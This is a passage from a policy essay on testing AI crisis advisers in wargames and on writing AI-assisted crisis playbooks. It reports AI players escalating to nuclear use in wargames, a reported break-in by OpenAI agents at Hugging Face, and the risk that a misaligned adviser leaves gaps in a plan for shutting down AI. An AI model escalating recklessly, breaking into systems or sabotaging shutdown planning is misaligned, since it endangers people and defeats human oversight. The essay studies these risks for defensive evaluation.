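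The number of plans is itself a problem. Two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of those 300 would be invalid, and an officer would need time and expertise to find them. An adviser that gives a minister five options, one of them subtly unworkable, creates the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

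In DASH 3, the best tool produced usable plans twice as often as the staff. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains why this comparison overstates the tool's advantage. Most participants knew air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting naval vessel, and an hour to solve them. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

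Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. The company behind the best tool had reorganised all the data and rewritten the descriptive passages so that its software could use them, while the staff had to remember what they had read. The Air Force also compares its best tool with typical human performance, and the public accounts omit the other tools' scores. Weather had caused trouble in DASH 2, but it entered DASH 3 only when the organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Readers can therefore infer little from the 97 per cent figure about whether the developers had fixed that weakness.

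Even if the AI won these trials fairly, most crisis advice would remain untested, because an officer can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach its target but not whether an escort will deter a neighbouring country. The colonel in charge of DASH 3 also told Breaking Defense that proposing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

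### Giving the control group a fair chance

The secretariat's control group, the officials who work without the AI, should be people who would handle a real blockade. Comparing the adviser with newcomers would make it look better than it is. The testers should assign officials to the AI team by lot, because volunteers are likely to be keener on the adviser and better at using it.

Both teams should also get the same preparation. If the supplier's engineers spend two weeks tidying the scenario files, the officials should have two weeks to study them. It would be better to give both teams the untidied files, since reports arrive that way in a real crisis and no engineer will have time to clean them. The supplier will object, because this will probably lower the adviser's scores.

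NSI's game shows two further things to settle beforehand. The people who play the neighbour should not hear either team's discussions or know which team has the AI. The testers should also decide how many times officials may repeat a question to the adviser. In a real crisis, an official who gets half an answer will ask again, so the secretariat should allow repeats and record every attempt, because a good reply that comes only on the third try takes more of the minister's time.

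### When the AI plays a country

Most published experiments make the AI a player that decides for a country, so their results are weaker evidence about how it would advise. A player has to commit its side to a move, often from a fixed menu and in order to win. An adviser sets out options for someone who may reject them all and who often knows things the adviser does not. If a model launches missiles as a player, the experiment does not show whether, as an adviser, it would recommend the launch just as readily or list it as the worst of five options.

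An early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), compared three OpenAI models with human players in a confrontation between the United States and China near Taiwan. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The figure of 107 sometimes given for the study is the first batch of players, whose backgrounds the researchers used to create simulated players.

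Each team had 21 possible actions across two rounds of decisions. GPT-3.5 matched how often the humans chose an action for 16 of the 21, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The simulated teams were more willing than the humans to use a new AI weapon in some settings, but they favoured holding fire unless fired upon. Lamparth and colleagues had told the models to imitate a team of people as accurately as possible. The scores therefore measure imitation, and a model with a low score could have chosen better or worse than the experts.

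The simulated teams were also poor imitations because their members hardly argued, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. An office that used a model in place of its human control group would save a great deal of money but lose the disagreements that make a staff useful. The saving is tempting because human exercises need so many experts. The study's 214 experts made up only about six teams for each of its eight versions of the scenario.

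All three models behind these 2024 results are long out of date. Payne's experiment used later models, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a random accident replaced a move with a more violent one.

Models fired tactical nuclear weapons, the less powerful kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The options included eight ways to concede, from a small concession to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

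Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline, and lost to every rival. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three quarters of its matches. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have called it restrained, perhaps too restrained. The secretariat should therefore include a deadline in half of its runs.

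In NSI's later game, held in November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés from NATO countries (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, stopped exports of Arctic oil, protested to the UN Security Council and released staged footage of the boarding. The attachés split over whether to press on or hold back.

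The attachés and outside specialists on Russia found the moves coherent and often realistic, but they found this Russia too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion, and it raised the pressure in small, regular steps almost regardless of what NATO did. This was partly because NSI's instructions had penalised escalation.

An AI opponent is cheap, quick and available at any hour, so the secretariat will want one for its 280 runs without human players. But an opponent can bias the results, as an umpire can. If it always responds in small steps, bold advice will look safe in every run. In at least some of the scenario families, the neighbour should occasionally act rashly, on a schedule the testers set beforehand. A specialist on the real country that the opponent represents should also read a sample of the games and say where the opponent behaved implausibly.

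### Why the models escalated

Panda and Reddie blame the escalation on the text that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They voice their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the published text that models are trained on.

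League and Dawson suggest that the goals in the game matter more than the model's disposition. They put two invented nuclear powers, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the AI players set their own aims. The two sides avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the sides still avoided war. When they finally told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

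League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say these runs cannot decide between the two explanations. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players could propose any move, while Payne's chose from a menu, and their players had no set goal until the last version. They do not know which difference mattered.

Payne's results suggest that both the model and the game affect how far a crisis escalates. In one scenario about defending an ally, Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear war within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. GPT-5.2 behaved differently, however, in scenarios with deadlines.

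It is hard to test whether training text explains a model's behaviour, because researchers have used it to explain opposite results. Panda and Reddie use it to explain why models are too ready to fight. Wolfe uses it, along with the penalty in the instructions, to explain why ChatGPT was too calm when playing Russia, since models trained on broad collections of writing tend towards reasonable, consensus answers. Payne suggests instead that training on human ratings may reward peaceful language and so make GPT-5.2 restrained until it faces certain defeat. Each account may be right about the model it describes, but none is enough to predict how an untested adviser will behave.

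A proper experiment would vary one feature at a time. The features are whether there is a goal, whether moves are free or chosen from a menu, and whether there is a deadline, which makes eight designs. Running each design ten times with three models takes 240 games. Testing only the secretariat's single adviser takes 80, more than a quarter of the budget. Running the same design more times would not be a substitute. As League and Dawson explain, every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand repetitions give a very precise result that may still be wrong.

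One good result therefore cannot certify an adviser, because it covers only one kind of game. In a crisis, what leaders say they want takes the place of the game's goal. The same adviser in the same blockade may give very different advice when told to "keep the port open" than when told to "get us through the winter without a war." Instructions can also backfire. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. The secretariat should write each of its leaders' likely instructions in two or three ways and see whether the advice changes more than it should.

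### Logging the reasoning and holding the review

A recommendation alone does not show whether the adviser understood the crisis or got lucky. Payne made each model assess the situation, forecast the opponent's next move with a level of confidence, and then act. Before each move, the models also had to announce what they intended to do, but they did not have to follow through. This lets testers check whether the forecast was accurate and whether the action was consistent with it.

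The secretariat can copy this order by having the adviser forecast the neighbour's response to each option before it recommends one. This would produce a lot of text. Payne's 329 turns came to about 780,000 words, or about 2,400 a turn. Officials will have time to read the adviser's full reasoning only for the runs that went wrong and a sample of the rest.

Wolfe describes a test in which NSI's instructions required only two or three sentences of reasoning each turn. ChatGPT mostly used them to describe what its move would achieve, so the specialists could not tell why it had preferred that move to another. Wolfe recommends asking which alternatives the model considered, why it rejected each one, and how its choice serves its stated aim.

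Even a fuller log can mislead graders. In one of Payne's games, Gemini identified the risk that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real attack, but predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and lost to a nuclear strike on that turn. Graders who reward an adviser for mentioning a risk would have given Gemini credit. League and Dawson also warn that a model's reported reasoning may differ from what produced its answer. A better check is to change one fact and run the scenario again. If the adviser recommends against an escort because the fuel will last 60 days, testers can cut the supply to ten days and see whether the recommendation changes.

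After a game with officials, testers hold a review to learn how the players used the advice. Panda and Reddie consider this review essential because players can explain the reasoning behind their decisions. The secretariat should hold it before anyone sees the marks, so that officials do not adjust their memories to fit them. It can ask officials which parts of the adviser's paper they used, which they rejected, and which they would have thought of anyway. Comparing the last of these answers with what the control group wrote gives some check on it.

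Testers should record officials' opinions of the adviser separately from its scores. According to Henley, participants' trust in the tools rose steadily during DASH 3. One said that some of the output was about an 80 per cent solution, which had increased her trust. Her reaction may have been sensible, but testers still need the scores to judge the adviser.

### What the large exercises of 2026 used AI for

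Armed forces now use AI in their biggest wargames, mainly to build and analyse them. The US Air Force first used its AI system, WarMatrix, in a two-week wargame in late March 2026 with more than 150 participants. According to Stassis in Military Times, the Air Force says the system speeds up scenario building and analysis and makes the results easier to trace and repeat. Her report does not mention advice to players or scoring of advice.

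The US Naval War College's Global 21 was larger, with over 700 participants and nine 20-hour days. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, written by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk and published by the maritime security group CIMSEC, describes how analysts there used an AI system called MAGE to search notes, orders and results for findings relevant to the game's questions. The analysts kept its findings separate from their own and then compared the two.

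Compton and colleagues found AI much better at describing the game than at identifying what had mattered in it. The tools often missed the importance of decisions that mattered only several moves later or in combination with something elsewhere. The researchers limit the finding to the tools on their secure network and the data from this game. It still bears on crisis advice, because a large part of an adviser's job is telling leaders which of 40 reports matters. Neither wargame set out to measure how well an AI does that job for decision-makers, so neither validated any advice.

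In Global 21, different umpires referred to the same ship by its hull number, a three-letter code or its name, and the record of one decision could be spread over a slide, a spreadsheet and somebody's notes. Compton and colleagues recommend a single identifier for every unit, and a time-stamped entry for every decision that links the player's stated reason to the result. Both are easy to set up before the first run, and would avoid the tedious work of reconstructing 300 runs from scattered notes at the end of the year.

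### Keeping the exercise out of the live system

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike on its way. According to the usual account, a technician had loaded a tape of exercise data into a computer that fed the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alarm within minutes. NORAD later built a separate facility for testing.

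Using an AI adviser in an exercise creates more ways for exercise data to be mistaken for real information. Many AI systems search an office's files before they answer, so months later an AI could cite a scenario report saved in the wrong folder as evidence that somebody has mined the port. Some systems also keep notes between sessions, which could carry exercise details into real work. An official might copy a paragraph from an exercise paper into a genuine assessment, and an AI might then summarise that assessment for a wider audience. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo reached the whole US military through similar steps, though nobody was running an exercise.

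The supplier could cause a slower leak by training the next version of the adviser on the exercises. An umpire decides the outcomes in an exercise, so the adviser would learn the umpire's beliefs about navies as though they were historical fact.

The secretariat should run its exercises on a separate copy of the adviser, on machines with no connection to the live one, and erase that copy's memory after each run. Copies of real reports may go into the exercise system, but nothing from it should enter the live system. The testers should put the word "exercise" on every page and screen that officials see, but only after the adviser has produced its text, because a label in its input would reveal that it was being tested.

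Separation makes the exercise less realistic. The DASH organisers used unclassified data because getting new software approved for the classified networks might have taken months, and their staff had to work with unfamiliar substitutes. The exercise copy can also fall behind the live one, so that the secretariat tests an adviser its leaders no longer use. Someone should compare the two versions before every batch of runs.

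An easy way to check whether exercise material has leaked into the live system is to include in each scenario a tanker with a name that no real ship has. After every exercise, an official searches the live files for that name and asks the live adviser about the vessel.

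## Writing and attacking playbooks in advance

The exercises show the secretariat where its adviser goes wrong, but they don't give the adviser more time to think in a crisis. Playbooks do, because before a blockade begins, an AI system can spend months of computing on plans for it and experts can review them. In the crisis, the adviser only has to recognise which plan fits and adapt it to details such as the first tanker's flag.

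Playbooks also give a misaligned adviser less opportunity to do harm, because critics can read its plan long before anyone depends on it. It could still recommend the wrong plan during a crisis, so officials should check for themselves that the plan fits the situation.

### From a scenario to a dated plan

The secretariat first chooses which crises to write playbooks for. Preparation helps most when leaders would have little time and the first steps take long to arrange. If mines appear outside the main port, a government without minesweepers needs a contract with someone who has them, and it can sign one a year in advance. A slow dispute over fishing rights can wait for fresh advice. If the secretariat writes playbooks for 15 of its 30 scenario families and leaves the rest without any until the testing year ends, it can see what the adviser does when no plan fits.

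For each family, officials write a one-page outline before reading anything an AI has produced, because people who have just read a fluent plan find it hard to imagine a different one. The adviser and a model from another developer then each draft a full plan. If one draft opens with talks and the other with an escort, the officials have found a choice that leaders can make in advance.

Every plan rests on assumptions, and the drafters should write each one as a statement that somebody could find to be false. "The neighbour's warships have not fired on anyone" is much better than "The neighbour does not want a war", which nobody can look up. The drafters should write the conditions for using and abandoning the plan in the same way. A finished playbook for the customs-zone family might contain the following.

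| Part of the playbook | Escort plan for a customs-zone blockade |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The neighbour's warships have stopped ships but fired on none; two frigates can sail within 24 hours; an ally will share satellite images |
| Use it if | Warships have turned back at least two tankers, and fuel stocks will last less than 40 days |
| Do not use it if | Anyone has found a mine in the shipping lane |
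| Parts nobody may change in the crisis | Rules on when the frigate may fire; an offer of talks before it sails |
| Parts the adviser may adapt | Route, timing, choice of frigate, wording of public statements |
| Abandon it if | Either side fires, or the neighbour accepts inspection by a third country |
| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if the law, the fleet or the ally's position changes |

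The row on parts that nobody may change is easy to overlook, but it matters because any change the adviser makes during the crisis is advice that no one has checked. An adviser allowed to rewrite everything would undo months of review. The conditions for abandoning the plan are the hardest part to write, because by the time they apply, leaders may have publicly promised to see the plan through. Each condition should therefore come with a first step for backing out, such as a statement that the ally has already agreed to issue.

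A red team then attacks the draft. It can ask what happens if an assumption is false, for example if the ally refuses to share the images the escort relies on. It can also look for a crisis that meets the conditions for use but in which the plan would be a disaster. For example, the neighbour might be turning tankers back because terrorists have hijacked one of them, and a frigate steaming towards its patrol boats would start a fight with a navy that was trying to help.

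Other AI systems can extend the attack with little extra effort. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool for "scenario planning on tap" that would run hundreds of simulations of a proposed action and identify the moments that decided the result. Forethought names validation and trust as the main obstacles, since the tool's AI "game master" has the same power over results as any umpire. The secretariat can still use such a tool to find weaknesses in a plan, because officials can judge each one on its merits, but the plan's success rate in the simulations would be weak evidence that it works.

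Someone outside the red team can test how thorough it is by planting flaws in the draft. Suppose they plant ten, and the red team finds eight of them along with 12 flaws that nobody planted. If it finds real flaws at the same rate, the draft originally had about 15 real flaws, and about three remain. Planted flaws are probably easier to spot than real ones, so the number remaining is probably higher.

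Lawyers and allies review the playbook next. Lawyers have to review it more than once because laws change. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the Defense Production Act, which gives the US president broad power over domestic industry in an emergency. A planner would naturally turn to it, but as of November 2025 its key authorities had expired and Congress had not renewed them. A planner who relied on them a year earlier would have left the president with a step that no longer had a legal basis. Allies can change their positions too, but if the secretariat shows its ally the escort plan in peacetime, it at least learns whether the ally is likely to provide the satellite images.

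Finally, the secretariat gives each playbook an expiry date and retires it then. CNAS notes that the US plan for responding to major cyber incidents, first published in 2016, went eight years without substantive revision while the threats changed dramatically. Each month, an AI can compare each playbook's assumptions with new information and list those that may no longer hold, for an official to confirm. The secretariat should also remove retired playbooks from the files the adviser searches, or the adviser may offer one to leaders.

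If each playbook takes officials ten working days, the 15 playbooks will take 150 days. With the 760 days the secretariat has already committed to scored runs and exercises, the whole programme would need more than four officials for a year.

### When playbooks do more harm than good

A playbook can make advice worse if the adviser applies it to a crisis it doesn't fit. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters.

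Suppose the secretariat has playbooks for half of the crises that might occur. This share is the coverage. In a covered crisis, the adviser picks the right playbook 90 per cent of the time, and its advice is then sound 95 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent of cases it applies the wrong playbook, and its advice is sound only 20 per cent of the time. Advice that it writes from scratch is sound 70 per cent of the time. In an uncovered crisis, the adviser either notices that no playbook fits and writes fresh advice, or fails to notice and applies the wrong playbook.

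The table shows 100 crises, first with an adviser that spots 80 per cent of those no playbook covers and then with one that spots 50 per cent.

| What happens | Sound advice if it spots 80 per cent | Sound advice if it spots 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, right playbook (45 crises) | 42.75 | 42.75 |
| Covered, wrong playbook (5 crises) | 1 | 1 |
| Uncovered, adviser notices (40 or 25 crises) | 28 | 17.5 |
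| Uncovered, adviser doesn't notice (10 or 25 crises) | 2 | 5 |
| Total out of 100 | 73.75 | 66.25 |

Without any playbooks, the adviser would give sound advice in 70 of the 100 crises. With the same playbooks, the first adviser would do so in about four more crises and the second in about four fewer. Let *s* be the share of uncovered crises that the adviser spots. The covered crises yield 43.75 sound pieces of advice whatever the value of *s*, and the uncovered ones yield 50 × (0.7*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)), or 10 + 25*s*. The adviser breaks even, with a total of 70, when *s* is 65 per cent.

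The break-even point depends heavily on the share of crises that have a playbook. If only a quarter have one, the adviser has to spot about 88 per cent of the uncovered crises before the playbooks help. If three quarters have one, the playbooks help very slightly even if the adviser never spots an uncovered crisis. An office is therefore most at risk when it has written only its first few playbooks. This assumes that the adviser spots uncovered crises equally well however many playbooks it has, but it may do better with three than with thirty because it has fewer to confuse.

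The same numbers determine how sure the adviser should be before it uses a playbook. If *p* is the probability that the playbook fits, using it gives sound advice with probability 0.95*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which exceeds the 70 per cent for fresh advice only when *p* is above two thirds. An adviser that thinks a playbook is only slightly more likely than not to fit should therefore write fresh advice. The secretariat should ask the adviser for this probability in every run and check how often the playbook did fit.

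The spotting rate is a particular concern. In its discussion of AI forecasting, Forethought observes that current language models often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything they have learned to handle. The secretariat can measure the rate directly, because its 15 families without playbooks provide up to 150 runs in which the right answer is that no plan fits. Some of these runs should closely resemble a crisis that a playbook covers, because telling a volcanic eruption from a customs zone is too easy to be a useful test.

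Good conditions for abandoning a plan can make up for an adviser's weakness at spotting crises that its playbooks don't cover. Suppose the conditions catch half of the wrongly applied plans early enough for the adviser to start again with its usual 70 per cent chance of sound advice. An adviser that spots only half of the uncovered crises would then give sound advice in about 74 per cent of all crises, the same as one that spots 80 per cent but has no such conditions. This estimate is a little generous, because starting again is harder once a plan is under way, for example after a frigate has sailed.

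### Checklists in the operating room

These inputs are invented, but other professions have long used prepared procedures, and medicine has tested them in controlled trials. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues, 2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Every team did better with the checklists, and overall the teams missed 6 per cent of lifesaving steps with them and 23 per cent without.

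This is strong evidence about crises that a prepared procedure covers. It shows little about what happens when a team picks up the wrong checklist, because the researchers tested responses to emergencies with established best practice. They also counted the steps that teams carried out on simulated patients, so the results don't show how many more real patients would survive.

Later results outside the simulator are less encouraging. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports a randomised trial in which primary-care staff handled simulated emergencies in their own workplaces, and checklists made no significant difference. The researchers point out that the earlier trials used volunteers in simulated environments. Many of the primary-care teams also struggled with basic skills, and staff used adrenaline injectors incorrectly in 76 per cent of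 instances. A checklist that reminds a nurse to give adrenaline is not much help if she can't work the injector. Similarly, a playbook that tells the secretariat to call for a frigate escort is not much help if the frigate's crew has never escorted a tanker.

### Three Mile Island and the trouble with diagnosis

In March 1979, a relief valve on a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. A gauge reading led them to think that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor's core melted before they understood what was wrong.

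Emergency procedures at the time were event-based, so operators had to identify the accident before they could follow the procedure for it. The operators at Three Mile Island misidentified theirs, so no procedure for the accident they were having could help them. After the accident, US regulators made plants rewrite their procedures, and the new ones were symptom-based. Operators watch a short list of vital functions, such as whether the chain reaction is under control and whether the core has enough cooling. If one is failing, they act to restore it, even if they don't yet know why it failed. The reactor maker Westinghouse kept event-based procedures for accidents that operators can identify, but gave the checks on vital functions priority over them.

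No US commercial reactor has melted down since, but the industry also improved its training, simulators and control rooms in the same years, so the new procedures are not the only likely cause. The reasoning behind the procedures applies well to crisis advice, where diagnosing the crisis usually means guessing at another government's motives.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. A huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players wanted to prepare for a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait if China had done it, but to cooperate rapidly with China if a rogue AI had. They could not do both, so some looked for "no-regret" actions that made sense whoever was responsible,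 such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over.

The secretariat can write a symptom-based playbook for blockades in the same way. Officials would watch how many days of fuel are left, whether the shipping lane is safe, and whether the neighbour's navy is answering the radio. If fuel falls below 40 days, they start rationing and buy cargoes for delivery by other routes, whether the neighbour wants fishing rights or a war. One such plan can serve in several families, which raises coverage. It cannot replace the escort plan, because whether to send a frigate depends on what the neighbour will do. It also relies on accurate readings, and an opponent can fake some of them, a problem reactor operators seldom have.

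### The wrong checklist on flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of geese about 3,000 feet above New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The first officer began the airline's checklist for the failure of both engines, which was the best one available but a poor fit. According to *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*, an article from the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet because airliners spend most of their flying time there. Airbus had not considered a version for low altitude, where a crew has very little time.

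The checklist was three pages long and had three parts. According to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the crew completed nine of the 15 steps in the first part and none in the other two. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that the first officer had spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that were beyond repair. The crew could not have known this, because no sensor on a commercial airliner's engine could identify the type of damage.

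The captain landed on the Hudson River and everyone on board survived. The crew never finished the checklist, but he had started the auxiliary power unit, a small backup generator. According to the FAA's list of the accident board's findings, this kept the aircraft's stall protection working. An adviser or minister who treats a playbook as a script would be less likely to take a step like that. But the good outcome can make the near-miss look better than it was. The NTSB attributed the success mostly to fortunate circumstances, including calm water, good visibility, a very experienced crew and boats close by.

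The NTSB found that the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude, and it recommended that manufacturers write one. A blockade playbook also needs a short version, with the most important steps first, in case leaders have six hours instead of two days. The section of the crew's checklist on landing on water was also inconsistent with the airline's separate checklist for it. Someone should compare all 15 playbooks to find similar contradictions, which an AI can do well.

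The investigators also found that Airbus had never checked whether pilots could meet the targets in its water-landing procedures, and that regulators hadn't required it to. The procedures assumed a descent rate of 3.5 feet per second at touchdown, but flight 1549 came down at 12.5, and the impact tore open the rear of the fuselage. Simulations after the accident showed that the average pilot was unlikely to meet all the targets without engine power. A red team that only reads the escort plan would miss a fault like that, but a one-day exercise at sea with two frigates and a chartered tanker could reveal it.

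### Crises that never occurred to anyone

The strategist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to him. Extra effort by the same people therefore won't remove every gap in a playbook.

Schelling was arguing for games, in which other people do things the planner did not expect. Involving other people also improves playbooks, up to a point. Shipping insurers, port managers and retired smugglers will think of crises that naval officers don't. An AI can suggest hundreds more in an hour, but models from different developers were trained on much of the same writing, so their lists may well have the same gaps.

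The secretariat can roughly estimate how many kinds of crisis it has missed. Suppose two groups work separately, and one lists 40 kinds of crisis while the other lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The second group thought of 24 of the first group's 40, or 60 per cent. If it thought of 60 per cent of all crises, its 30 imply a total of about 50. Together the groups have listed 46, which leaves about four that neither thought of. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The method can't identify the missing crises, and it almost certainly undercounts them, because a crisis that one group finds hard to imagine is usually hard for the other to imagine too.

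The practical answer to Schelling is to assume that plans will always miss some crises and to train the adviser to flag them. In the worked example, an office whose plans cover 50 per cent of crises, with an adviser that always spots an uncovered one, would get sound advice nearly 79 per cent of the time. Raising coverage to 60 per cent would lower that to about 71 per cent if the adviser spotted only half of the uncovered crises.

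### Plans that exist to reassure people

The sociologist Lee Clarke raised a more cynical objection in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, arguing that organisations often write plans for disasters they have no idea how to handle, because a plan persuades the public, the regulators and the organisation itself that somebody is in control. He called these plans "fantasy documents". One of his examples is the oil industry's plan for spills in Alaska's Prince William Sound, which promised a response within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service, and help took more than twice as long to arrive.

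AI makes this problem worse. Writing a fantasy document used to take a committee several months of tedious work, which limited how many were written. A language model can write a hundred in a night, each with confident-sounding timetables and a legal annex. A minister with that many plans may feel prepared, and will have a reassuring answer when an opposition politician asks about blockades.

The best defence is for the secretariat to physically test whatever it can. An official can ring the numbers in the playbook on a Sunday evening or, without giving a reason, ask the navy how many frigates could sail tomorrow. Each playbook should have a page that lists which steps people have tried, when they tried them and what went wrong. If that page is blank, leaders should treat the plan as untested. Each plan also needs a named official who can retire it without embarrassment, because officials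 are unlikely to admit that a plan is unworkable if doing so would leave them without one.

This doesn't fully answer Clarke. The whole plan depends on how the neighbour reacts to an escort, and nobody can rehearse that. Clarke's test is whether an organisation has any relevant experience to plan from. Most navies have some experience of escorting ships, but no government has any experience of containing a rogue AI that has spread around the world.

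### An opponent who has read the plan

A playbook predicts what a government will do, so it is valuable to the other side. If the neighbour learns that the escort plan starts when its warships turn back a second tanker, it can turn back one and let the next through, then repeat this for months. Worse, it can trigger the plan on purpose to draw a frigate into waters where its submarines are waiting.

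Secrecy helps, although every lawyer and ally who reviews the plan makes a leak more likely. To limit that risk, the secretariat could show the ally only the part about satellite images. The playbook can also leave some choices to chance, for example by listing two acceptable routes and having an official toss a coin on the day. Conditions should include patterns as well as single events, so that five delays in a month count as much as two refusals.

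Some parts of a plan work better when the neighbour knows about them. A threat deters only if the other side has heard it, as Schelling stressed in his work on bargaining. If the government has decided always to defend a tanker under fire, it gains by saying so in peacetime. The secretariat could therefore sort each playbook into parts to publish and parts to hide, which would also force it to think about what each part is for.

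An outsider may be able to guess an AI-written playbook without ever seeing it. If the adviser runs on a commercial model, the neighbour may be able to buy access to the same one, describe the blockade from the other side and ask what the government is likely to do. To measure this risk, the red team can give a fresh copy of the model only public information and ask it to predict the plan. If it correctly predicts the route, the timing and the conditions, the secretariat should change them. Plans that depend on people's choices and secret facts are harder to guess, which is another reason to have officials write the first outline.

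### What planners learn by planning

The last objection is that using AI could improve a government's plans while making its officials worse at planning. A reader with experience in scenario planning raised this in a reply to Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a summary of the design sketches. The reader argued that the process is often worth more than the output, because the main benefit comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future for a while. If an AI did that work, senior officials might lose the skill of exploring possible futures, and the future consequences of their decisions might feel more remote to them. The range of options might also shrink, since people with unwritten knowledge of the situation would no longer contribute. The reader called none of these problems "fatal".

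The third loss is the most dangerous for the secretariat. An official in the port authority may know that the backup fuel terminal floods every spring. If nobody has written this down, no AI will include it, and officials following the playbook will send tankers there in April. The loss of skill matters too, because somebody has to notice when a plan no longer fits, which is difficult for an official who has never argued about it.

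Forethought presents its tool mainly as a way for people to explore more possibilities than they would otherwise consider, so the two sides are closer than they seem. The secretariat could let the AI do most of the drafting while officials write the outlines, attack the drafts and decide when to abandon each plan. Every official who might use a playbook in a crisis should have spent at least a day trying to find ways it could fail. That takes longer than reading it, and the secretariat will feel pressure to skip it each time the AI improves.

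There is no good experiment on how much understanding officials would retain from attacking a playbook. The secretariat could run a small one in which one group of officials attacks a playbook and another group only reads it. Three months later, both groups would get a scenario that the plan almost fits. If the readers apply the plan anyway while the attackers notice the problem, the extra days spent attacking it were worthwhile.

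### Playbooks for AI emergencies

Much of the recent demand for playbooks concerns crises that AI itself might cause. After RAND's four games, Smith and colleagues listed five playbooks that the players wanted or seemed to need. They cover messages to the public, rapid international cooperation, the targeted shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure, continuing research on AI cyber defences during an attack, and rules of engagement for threats such as a rogue AI.

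Players wished for these playbooks while under pressure in a game, and nobody has tested whether the playbooks would have helped them. Some would be hard to write. For example, players disagreed about whether the government should encourage citizens to destroy robots and other machines that might be dangerous, or discourage it because the country might need them. A committee could still disagree after a year, but it would be better placed to settle the question than a cabinet with an hour.

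CNAS urges the US government to write policy playbooks that list its legal powers and other tools for responding to emerging AI risks, along with who needs to hear about them. It also wants the government's cybersecurity agency to work with AI companies to update separate playbooks for handling incidents that have already begun. Its main argument is speed, since an ordinary federal regulation can take two or three years. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, had earlier called for formal plans for specific AI threats, with triggers for activating them and regular drills to reveal their faults. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, argue for a European preparedness plan.

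None of these proposals asks an AI to write the plans, and there seems to be no public example of a government using AI-written crisis playbooks. The AI tools in the US Air Force's trials did write plans, but for immediate use. The nearest suggestion is in *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that urges every organisation working on AI to keep a detailed plan for a sudden crisis and update it twice a year. Its writer hopes that in-house language models will one day read an organisation's messages and keep such plans current. Some people told the writer that similar planning had helped them respond when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which is encouraging but anecdotal.

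A government that does want AI help with its playbooks should still have people write the one for shutting down AI systems, and use AI systems only to attack it. A misaligned system would have an obvious motive to leave a gap in that plan, and a gap is much harder to see than a bad instruction. Smith and colleagues say that future RAND games may give players ready-made playbooks to criticise, and a shutdown plan would be a good one to start with.

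## What a track record can prove

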